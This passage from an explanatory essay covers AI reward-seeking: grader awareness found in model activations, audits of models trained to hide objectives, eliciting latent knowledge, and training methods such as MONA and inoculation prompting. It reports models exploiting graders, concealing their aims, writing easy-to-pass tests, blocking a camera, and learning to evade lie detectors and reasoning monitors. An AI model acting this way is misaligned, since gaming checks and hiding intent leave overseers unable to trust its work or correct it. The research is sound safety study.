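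The 5% could be too low. If an episode has 5,000 tokens and the model's activations reflect the grader at 20 of them, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of those 20 only about 18% of the time. The 5% could also be too high. If the autoencoder and classifier produced a false alarm for just one token in 1,000, and these errors were independent, they would wrongly flag 4.9% of episodes, nearly the whole reported figure. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness isn't an artifact of the autoencoder, but the rate is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

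An independent reviewer raised a related problem in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. The models that evaluate Claude come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The classifier that judges descriptions of Claude's activations here is also based on Claude. A blind comparison with human judges would be a useful check.

Anthropic released its next model as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) divides coding environments into those at higher and lower risk of "grader hacking", where a model exploits an AI grader to get more reward. The classifiers found more grader awareness in the high-risk environments, including almost all of the exploitative kind. Most of the awareness was passive, meaning that the activations seemed to reflect a belief that grading would happen but no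 plan to act on it.

Because the autoencoder's output can include made-up content, Anthropic checked its results with a simpler method. It recorded the model's activations on a plain sentence about an assistant writing code, and on versions of the sentence that mentioned training, grading or an AI judge. It used the differences to compute several directions for grader awareness. Activations from the high-risk environments aligned more closely with these directions than activations from other environments. Within the high-risk environments, transcripts that the autoencoder had flagged aligned more closely than the rest.

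*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises this as the model tracking more and less hackable environments "with distinct internal representations". The measurement supports the narrower claim that activations in the two groups of environments differ in how strongly they align with ideas about grading. The model might represent the presence of a grader without representing how easy that grader is to fool.

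Grader awareness also grew during training in the high-risk environments, the passive kind more than the exploitative kind. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the representation

These results show that the network contained information about graders. To test whether the model used this information, Anthropic steered against three grader-awareness vectors in a sample of the high-risk environments, keeping the steering weak enough that output quality barely dropped. It also tried a control vector based on two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

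Anthropic counted how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common. It also lowered the part of the reward that depended on the model's behaviour. The most specific vector, for using a style that exploits an AI judge, lowered it most.

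This is much stronger evidence than the 5% figure for Opus 4.8, because it shows that a representation of grading contributed to behaviour that the graders rewarded. Anthropic also doesn't consider these habits obviously desirable, so approval and quality may differ here. But Anthropic didn't systematically measure the steering's other effects, though it observed that the content of the model's solutions changed much less than their presentation. If someone also ran independent tests and found the code just as correct after steering, while its reward had fallen, that would be good evidence that the representation mainly served approval.

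Suppressing grader awareness had a mostly superficial effect and didn't severely increase misaligned behaviour. Anthropic suggests a further experiment that would steer the model towards grader awareness, to test whether the representation makes it more likely to exploit its tasks.

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's use inside the company, so some of the habits that depend on it may weaken after training. Other features of the training tasks also affect these habits. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. All of this work used a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

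Steering results can also be misleading, as an experiment on Opus 4.8 shows. Anthropic steered against three vectors for awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved moderately more often. The control vectors also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and one of them reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real vectors did. Some of the effect therefore probably came from the disturbance that steering with any vector causes.

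### An audit of a model built to please its reward model

Anthropic knew what it was looking for when it studied grader awareness. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim without knowing in advance what it was. They built a model organism that exploits the biases of reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to act on most of these biases and conceal why.

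Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. Their methods included prompts designed to elicit the objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not discover the objective.

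The game suggests that access matters a great deal, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which helped more. The training data also included documents that explicitly described the biases. A model that became a reward-seeker through ordinary reinforcement learning would have no such documents for an auditor to find.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone can study, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it on the same documents. To teach it to exploit the biases, they generated several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many relevant biases they exploited, and used DPO to favour the high-scoring ones. They kept five biases out of this stage.

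The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases, and DPO made it do so more often. DPO had not rewarded it for exploiting those five, so it must have combined what it had learned from text about reward models with a general tendency to seek high scores from them. A model that had learned only the rewarded habits would not have done this. Another version, trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, generalised less well.

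A final stage of training taught the model to hide its objective. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could often get the model to mention reward-model biases. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it knew the objective or could write the beginning of the model's replies.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods from the original study. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's odd behaviour. In the original study, they revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, they almost never did so after the last stage of training. An auditor who relied on conversation alone would probably have passed this model.

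The researchers examined the model's activations using a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the original Llama model. They looked at the 20 features most active at one point in the chat format. One was active where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, adding needless decimal places or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the model had connected many unrelated habits to one idea.

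In the original Llama model, however, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, along with some material on machine learning. An auditor who found it without knowing the secret might have missed its significance. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a new game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped. The finding is also only a correlation. Switching the feature off and counting how many biases the model still exploited would show whether the model depends on it.

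### Getting a network to report what it knows

Instead of interpreting features, an inspector could try training another network to answer questions about what the model knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. To predict accurately what the vault's camera will show, it has learned what is happening in the vault. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI would know that the diamond was gone, but a person watching the screen would not.

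The developers add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could do equally well:

- A direct translator finds out what the AI believes about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that.

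The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, and differ when the thief has fooled the camera. The direct translator corresponds to the small critic's truth-only weights, and the human simulator to its belief-only weights. Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, just as they favour the belief-only weights.

One proposed solution is to add a penalty for complexity during training, a kind of regulariser, in the hope that reading off the AI's belief is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a case in which each proposal would fail, and here they consider an AI that understands the world in far more detail than people do. The direct translator may become more complex as the AI does, because it has to connect the AI's concepts to human ones, while the human simulator needs only a model of how people think.

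Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 50,000 bits to describe and a direct translator takes 20 bits for each of the AI's relevant concepts. With 1,000 concepts the translator takes 20,000 bits, so the penalty favours it, but with 10,000 concepts it takes 200,000 bits and the penalty favours the human simulator. The penalty would then work on the systems that developers can check most easily and fail on the more capable ones. This counterexample shows that the method could fail, but it wouldn't necessarily fail on any particular network, because a real AI might keep a simple representation of whether the diamond is there, even if it also represents many other things.

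Later experiments turned parts of this problem into tests with known answers. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. The task is to determine, when every measurement is positive, whether the outcome occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

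Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They finetuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained linear probes on prompts where the model answered truthfully and tested them on prompts with "Bob". The probes' outputs usually matched the right answer even though the model gave the wrong one, especially for probes on the network's middle layers.

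The measure was AUROC, the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. If AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.4 in untruthful ones, the probe would raise the 0.4 to about 0.85. On questions harder than those used to train them, the probes recovered 75% of the gap. A separate method, which looks for unusual internal activity, detected untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

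This shows that a probe can learn to read the truth even when something else would fit its training examples equally well. In this experiment, the main alternative was the answer the model was about to give. A chatbot's world model also contains the rater's beliefs, which may be represented in the same layers as the truth and may agree with it far more often than Bob's answers do. The experiments used much smaller models than Claude Mythos 5, so we can't tell from them how well such probes would work on it.

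Finding out what a critic depends on is easier than building a reporter that is always honest. An inspector can use popular misconceptions, where experts know the truth and surveys show what most people believe. She can fit one direction for truth and another for raters' beliefs, then check that each predicts the right label on misconceptions not used in the fitting. She can then alter each direction separately and compare the changes in the critic's score. But she has no labels for questions that no expert can answer, so she would have to assume that the direction for truth still means the same thing there.

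## Training methods meant to favour good values over reward

In Skade's argument, raters make mistakes, and the world model learns enough about the raters to predict those mistakes. The critic uses the predictions because they improve its forecasts of reward, and the system then plans to win approval. A training method can help by making any one of these steps fail, and most methods proposed so far act on only one.

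### Keeping the AI ignorant of its raters

Skade's first proposal in *What Values May an AI Learn?* is meant to make reward-seeking less likely by limiting what the AI's world model contains. Developers would try to keep the AI from learning about reward or about how companies train AIs. Ideally, they would also keep the world model from representing the people who give the reward. Skade reports no experiments.

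The small critic from the Great Wall example shows how a critic's limits could keep it from learning raters' mistakes. Suppose raters misjudge 5% of claims and the critic can detect only whether a claim is true. True claims then earn 0.95 on average and false ones 0.05, so the critic learns to score true claims far higher. The mistakes are still in the data, but this critic can't distinguish them from noise.

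That works only if nothing else reveals where the raters go wrong. A critic that can see the topic of a conversation can learn that "yes" earns approval when someone asks about the Great Wall, without representing any rater. But it would have to learn each misconception separately, and what it learned wouldn't carry over to new ones. Ignorance of the raters might therefore replace a general policy of pleasing them with a list of particular errors, which would be a real improvement.

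Keeping an AI ignorant could make it much less capable. The world model in Skade's chatbot is there to predict users' replies, so it needs to represent their beliefs. A tutor that couldn't represent a student's beliefs would also be bad at correcting the student. Hiding facts about how companies train AIs should reduce capability much less, except in an AI meant to help with AI research. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes accepts that ignorance would work in principle, but doubts that an AI could know so little about its situation and still be capable enough to help protect the world from other AIs that know a great deal.

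Some evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model ignorant of specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small language models. The models stayed ignorant through substantial later finetuning on such text, with little loss of other abilities, although they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. Facts about pathogens appear mostly in technical writing, whereas almost any conversation contains evidence of what people like to hear. The result is therefore more encouraging for using filtering to hide how training works from a model than for using it to hide what people approve of. A capable model may also work out that a grader exists, as o3 seemed to do when it searched for graders that nobody had mentioned.

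Developers can check whether a model's ignorance has lasted by questioning successive checkpoints about training and looking for representations of a grader in their activations. The documents used in contrastive finetuning describe graders and would end that ignorance, so developers should run that test only on a copy of the model and then delete the copy.

### Stopping the critic early

Skade's second proposal is that developers instil good values at the start and freeze the critic before it learns to score reward itself highly. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he distinguishes learning beliefs from learning desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, and someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire. A useful AI has to keep learning about the world, but developers might be able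 to switch off the process that updates its desires. According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an agent together with a process that keeps matching its desires to reward is a reward maximiser, while the agent without that process acts on whatever desires it has.

Byrnes thinks the loss of capability would be tolerable. Planning doesn't require new desires but learned habits do, so the size of the loss depends on how much of an AI's ability comes from each. If the AI needs some new desires, developers could keep them too weak to override the ones that matter.

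Byrnes is much more worried about the timing, because he doubts that a critic learns the intended values first. Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting, and it works when a network learns the real pattern before the noise. In 2020 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a hopeful version for AI values, in which the intended values are simpler than a detailed model of how people collected the data, so the network learns them first. Byrnes points out that "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a critic to learn the second rule sooner, because people visibly react when they catch someone. In that case, developers would have no early period of good values to preserve.

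The small critic shows the problem if it starts untrained, as Skade's does. It learns by the same rule as before, adding 0.5 × (reward − score) to the weight of every input that was 1. The belief input now records whether a typical user would believe the answer.

| Who rates | Conversation | Reward | Weight on truth | Weight on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Start | | 0 | 0 |
| | True answer about Canberra | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
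| | True answer about the Great Wall | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expert | Start | | 0 | 0 |
| | True answer about the Great Wall | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | True answer about Canberra | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| | False answer about the Great Wall | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

With typical users as raters, the critic never gives more weight to the truth than to what the rater believes. The best time to stop training is after the conversation about Canberra, and the critic would then score the true and false answers about the Great Wall equally. With an expert rater, stopping after three conversations leaves a critic that scores the true answer at 0.75 and the false one at 0.125. Stopping early preserves good values only if the early ratings were good enough to produce them. Even then, if the world model represented the rater as an expert, the critic could follow the expert's beliefs instead of the truth, since the two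 matched every time.

A frozen critic also can't correct its mistakes. Byrnes attributes goal misgeneralization to developers failing to update an AI's desires, and specification gaming to updates that make things worse. If the actor keeps searching for plans that the frozen critic scores highly, it will tend to exploit the critic's errors, much as optimisation exploited errors in the fixed reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

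The proposal doesn't carry over easily to current language models. In PPO, the actual reward enters every update, so the policy would keep adapting to the raters even if its critic stopped learning. GRPO doesn't use a critic. To prevent this adaptation, developers would have to end reinforcement learning altogether and would lose whatever abilities further training would have added.

Anyone who tries this should test every checkpoint on questions where truth and popular belief differ. After the freeze, independent judges should examine the plans that the critic scores highest, because those plans are the most likely to exploit it.

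### Better ratings with AI help

Developers can also try to reduce the raters' mistakes. An AI assistant might check a claim for the rater, or two assistants might argue opposite sides. The recent experiments most useful for Skade's argument are about beliefs that people already hold firmly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change with the help of AI advisers. Judges who heard two advisers argue against each other were 4–10% more accurate than judges who talked to a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, the improvement was up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but 4.7% for sceptics.

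So the raters with the most misconceptions to correct improved least. The study also measured people's judgements without training a model on them. Reducing the rater's errors only delays the point at which modelling the rater becomes worthwhile, as in the description-length calculation. The assistant will also share some of the rater's remaining errors, and if it comes from the same family as the model in training, that model may be rather good at predicting those shared errors.

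Paul Christiano has said he is most optimistic about reinforcement learning in which the reward function "gets smarter in parallel" with the agent. Byrnes guessed that he meant using AI assistants to catch sneaky behaviour, and objected that the assistants might be scheming too. A commenter replied that the process could start with a person, who isn't scheming, and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next AI. Another commenter compared the plan to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and one easily gets too far ahead. Developers would need some way to notice if the agent had got too far ahead of its overseers.

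One could keep a set of questions with known answers and, at every new checkpoint, use it to measure how often the assisted raters misjudge the model's answers.

### Approval for each step

Some ways of exploiting a grader take several steps. A chatbot might first persuade a user of something false and later win approval by agreeing with it. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method meant to prevent such plans.

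Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it. With MONA, a step gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of whether it was a sensible thing to do. The overseer may consider the long-term effects, but training never rewards the agent for effects that the overseer didn't foresee. If a is the overseer's approval, the target for a step changes from r + γV(s′) to

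r + a

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training without discounting credits the thorough tests with 0.6 and the trivial ones with 1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. If an overseer gives the thorough tests an approval score of 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.2, MONA trains the agent to write thorough tests. These numbers are invented, but Farquhar and colleagues used a task of this kind, and ordinary training led their model to write tests that were easy to pass.

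The researchers also tested MONA in two other environments. In one, a language model summarised loan applications and decided on them, and ordinary training taught it to hide sensitive information about the applicant in the summary. In the other, an agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so it could collect reward for moving extra boxes. MONA prevented the multi-step exploit in all three environments, but they were small and the researchers knew what the exploit would look like.

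MONA removes the reward for influencing the rater over time, but a model can still earn reward by telling the rater what he already believes. It therefore doesn't address Skade's central case, in which a false answer about the Great Wall can win a mistaken rater's approval in a single step.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit an AI's capabilities too much. He believes an AI has to want things about the future to be effective at all. MONA also can't teach a strategy whose merits the overseer doesn't see. A commenter who favours MONA replied that even ordinary training rewards an AI only for what happens within some limited period, so seeking power should appeal to the AI only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes answered that planning isn't tied to the length of past training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another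 commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because many valuable tasks need long memory and are hard to split into parts.

Which side is right depends a good deal on the kind of work. An experienced programmer can tell whether tests are thorough without waiting for the final program, so relying on approval probably sacrifices little capability there. The first month of an original research project is much harder to judge. Byrnes thinks that current training of language models resembles MONA in some ways and that this limits the damage, but he expects companies to give up some of that protection for more capability.

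A developer can compare a MONA-trained model with one trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. If the ordinary model earns much more reward through steps that reviewers dislike, the reviewers should check whether it has found an exploit or a good strategy they didn't recognise.

### Permission to use the exploit

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the faulty reward in place but tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable for this task. They remove that statement before anyone uses the model. The method is meant to change what the model learns about itself from being rewarded for cheating. A model that has permission to cheat is following instructions when it does so, rather than practising disobedience.

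How much training has to change the model may also matter. Suppose training raises the rate of cheating to 99%. If the model initially cheats 5% of the time, its log-odds of cheating have to rise by about 7.5. If giving the model permission to cheat already brings the rate to 90%, training has to add only about 2.4. A smaller change leaves less to carry over into situations where nobody has given permission.

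In Anthropic experiments in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat during training also began to misbehave in other ways. Changing one line of the system prompt reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases during training.

Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that after inoculation and some other treatments, finetuned models looked well behaved on the usual test questions, but misaligned behaviour returned when the prompts resembled the training context. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss this remaining misalignment. The tests should also include prompts that resemble the training tasks, with and without permission to use the exploit, and some that forbid it.

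The method also relies on what the model learned from human text about permission and disobedience. Skade's critic starts untrained, so it has no such associations. If the falsehood about the Great Wall received approval, the critic would learn to score it highly regardless of the prompt, unless it learned to treat the permission as a separate condition.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes expects any reward based only on visible behaviour to teach an AI that undetected rule-breaking is fine. He thinks a safe reward has to depend partly on what the AI is thinking, though he doesn't claim this is enough. A reward for curiosity also depends on the AI's thoughts, but he thinks it makes the problem worse.

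Byrnes models a better reward on human social feeling. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes that the brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes people feel pleasure when their friends and idols think well of them and displeasure when those people think badly of them. Imagining the reaction produces a weaker version of the feeling. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person turned their attention to how others see them 10,000 times a day. A companion drive, sympathy reward, makes people feel good when they believe a friend is happy and bad when they believe a friend is suffering.

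This could make someone honest when nobody is watching. A person who considers lying pictures a friend finding out, and the thought is immediately unpleasant. Skade suggests that the strength of the feeling may depend less on the chance of discovery than on how much the person thinks about it. The earlier agent earned 1 for finishing a task properly and 1.2 for a forbidden shortcut that nobody noticed. If the thought of disapproval subtracts 0.5, the unnoticed shortcut brings only 0.7. Finishing the task properly then brings more reward even when detection is impossible, so the rewards no longer train the critic to make an exception for undetected shortcuts.

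*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a spider to explain why the brain might never learn that imagined disapproval is harmless. Evolution could build a detector for the sight of a big spider, but not for the knowledge that one is nearby. If the critic alone generalised from seen spiders to unseen ones, it would soon learn that unseen spiders bring no penalty, and people would feel safe as soon as they shut their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the reward function itself contains a learned predictor, which produces a real penalty when a thought sufficiently resembles the sight of a spider.

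Byrnes suggests that compassion works in a similar way. A predictor learns to recognise people when they are physically present. When they are absent, it still responds to thoughts about them, but its learning rate drops to zero, so nothing can retrain it. He imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse by a supernatural being, who would destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of what happens to the aliens is itself unpleasant.

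Byrnes considers this selective form of stopping more promising than stopping the whole critic at once. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be an honesty detector that learns only from claims experts have checked. On all other claims, it would contribute to the reward without learning from the raters' reactions. This design is only an illustration, and it would still need a way to read honesty from the chatbot's activations.

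The human example is only partly reassuring, because approval reward leads people to help one another but Byrnes also blames it for sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy. Its effect depends on whose approval a person wants. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and someone who admires ruthless people may become ruthless. An AI that wanted its users' approval in this way might flatter them. People can also avoid unpleasant thoughts. Byrnes compares this to a park visitor who might pick up one piece of litter but would walk away from a dumpster's worth. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* added that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter credited much of the later compassion to culture and deliberate reasoning.

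The proposal is still far from complete. A programmer would have to find the thoughts that represent a person, or that person's opinion, in a world model that learned its own concepts, and decide whose approval counts and how strong the reward should be. Byrnes says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his account of human social instincts needs much more work, especially experimental data to support what he calls "armchair hypothesizing". When he wrote *Social drives 2*, he had not yet decided whether developers should build such rewards into an AI at all.

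### When the model learns to defeat the reading

A reward based on a model's thoughts also gives the model a reason to change how those thoughts look. A commenter pointed out to Byrnes, who agreed in part, that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would fit this reward too, because getting away with it would include faking the internal sign of sincerity.

Several experiments support the commenter. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) trained models on data labelled partly by a lie detector that reads a model's activations. Some models became honest, while others learned to deceive in ways the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate and when training kept the model close to its starting point. In a more natural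 coding task, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that models could learn to avoid triggering the detector by adding a justification for a hard-coded answer. The models' internal representations also drifted during reinforcement learning even when there was no penalty, so a detector can stop working without anyone training against it.

The detector's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 1, an undetected lie gets 1.2 and a detected lie gets −1. A lie that the detector catches with probability d gets 1.2 − 2.2d on average, which is more than an honest answer gets if d is below about 9%. A detector that catches 95% of all lies can still miss almost every lie of one kind, so training can still favour lying if the model learns to tell that kind of lie.

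Developers who train a model against one reading of whether it is lying should keep a second reading out of training entirely, and check that second reading against cases where they know independently that the model lied. If the reading used in training detects fewer and fewer lies while the number of known lies stays the same, the model has probably learned to evade that reading.

### Setting the critic's values directly

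If a critic is a separate component, developers could try to edit its values without using rewards. Byrnes described such a plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that the person they admire most calls the moon wonderful, and that they become passionate about it as a result. They might then collect moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, because any plan involving the moon would appeal to them more. Similarly, developers could find the activations that represent "human flourishing" in an AI's world model and make the critic assign them a very high value.

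Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, made a similar suggestion in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). Developers would prompt the AI to think about something like helping people get what they want, then press what he calls a "set value to max" button. This would strengthen the connections from the currently active concepts to the critic. Herd says developers would still have to choose the right goal, find the concept and deal with values that shift later.

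For the small critic, the edit would set the weight on truth to 1 and the weight on belief to 0. But the earlier calculation began with those weights. Each mistaken rating then halved the weight on truth, and the next ordinary conversation restored only half of the loss. Byrnes therefore wants to stop or limit further updates, so that no other desire can become comparably strong. If developers held the weight on truth at 1 and capped the weight on belief at 0.2, the critic would always score the true answer about the Great Wall at 1 and the false one at no more than 0.2. Keeping the value this way would also make the critic predict the raters' approval badly from then on.

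Byrnes lists many ways the plan could fail. The activations that occur when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words rather than the concept itself. For a concept such as being sincerely helpful, developers would have to find a moment when the AI is being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere. They would also have to make the edit after the AI understands the concept but before it can resist or hide its thoughts. If they set all its other values to zero, it might not recharge its batteries. If they let it value useful habits again, those habits could later compete with the goal they were meant to serve.

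Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, mainly because concepts change as an AI learns. "Human flourishing" is a loose set of associations, and new technology could create situations that match some of them and violate others. An AI without human social instincts couldn't keep checking how the idea feels in those situations, as a person can, so it might extend the concept in ways that people would find blatantly wrong.

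A commenter on Herd's post questioned whether the critic holds a person's preferences at all. Heroin would excite the reward system of almost anyone who tried it, yet most people don't want it, and the commenter attributed this to what the actor has learned. Herd replied that when people imagine an outcome before acting, the critic estimates how good it would be. Skade's chatbot also uses its critic this way, so the plan suits it better than it suits a system that stops using its critic after training. Neither Byrnes nor Herd reports an experiment with an AI. A developer who tried the edit would need to check that the chosen activations respond to the concept in unfamiliar cases and that the system's plans change as intended, then repeat both checks as the world model learns.

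| Method | Step it changes | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding reward and raters | The world model learns to predict raters | Filtering kept small models ignorant of some biology | Question checkpoints and look for a grader in their activations |
| Stopping the critic early | The critic keeps fitting mistaken ratings | Argument only | Test checkpoints where truth and popular belief differ |
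| AI-assisted rating | Raters make mistakes | Debate improved people's accuracy | Measure errors on the newest model's answers |
| MONA | Later rewards reinforce earlier steps | Worked in three small environments | Compare with ordinary training and review the steps |
| Inoculation prompting | Cheating spreads to other behaviour | 75–90% less misalignment in one set of experiments | Use prompts that resemble training |
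| Rewards that read thoughts | Undetected misconduct costs nothing | Analogy with people; models sometimes evade detectors | Keep a second reading out of training |
| Setting critic values by concept | Ratings determine what the critic values | Argument only | Test the concept in new cases, repeatedly |
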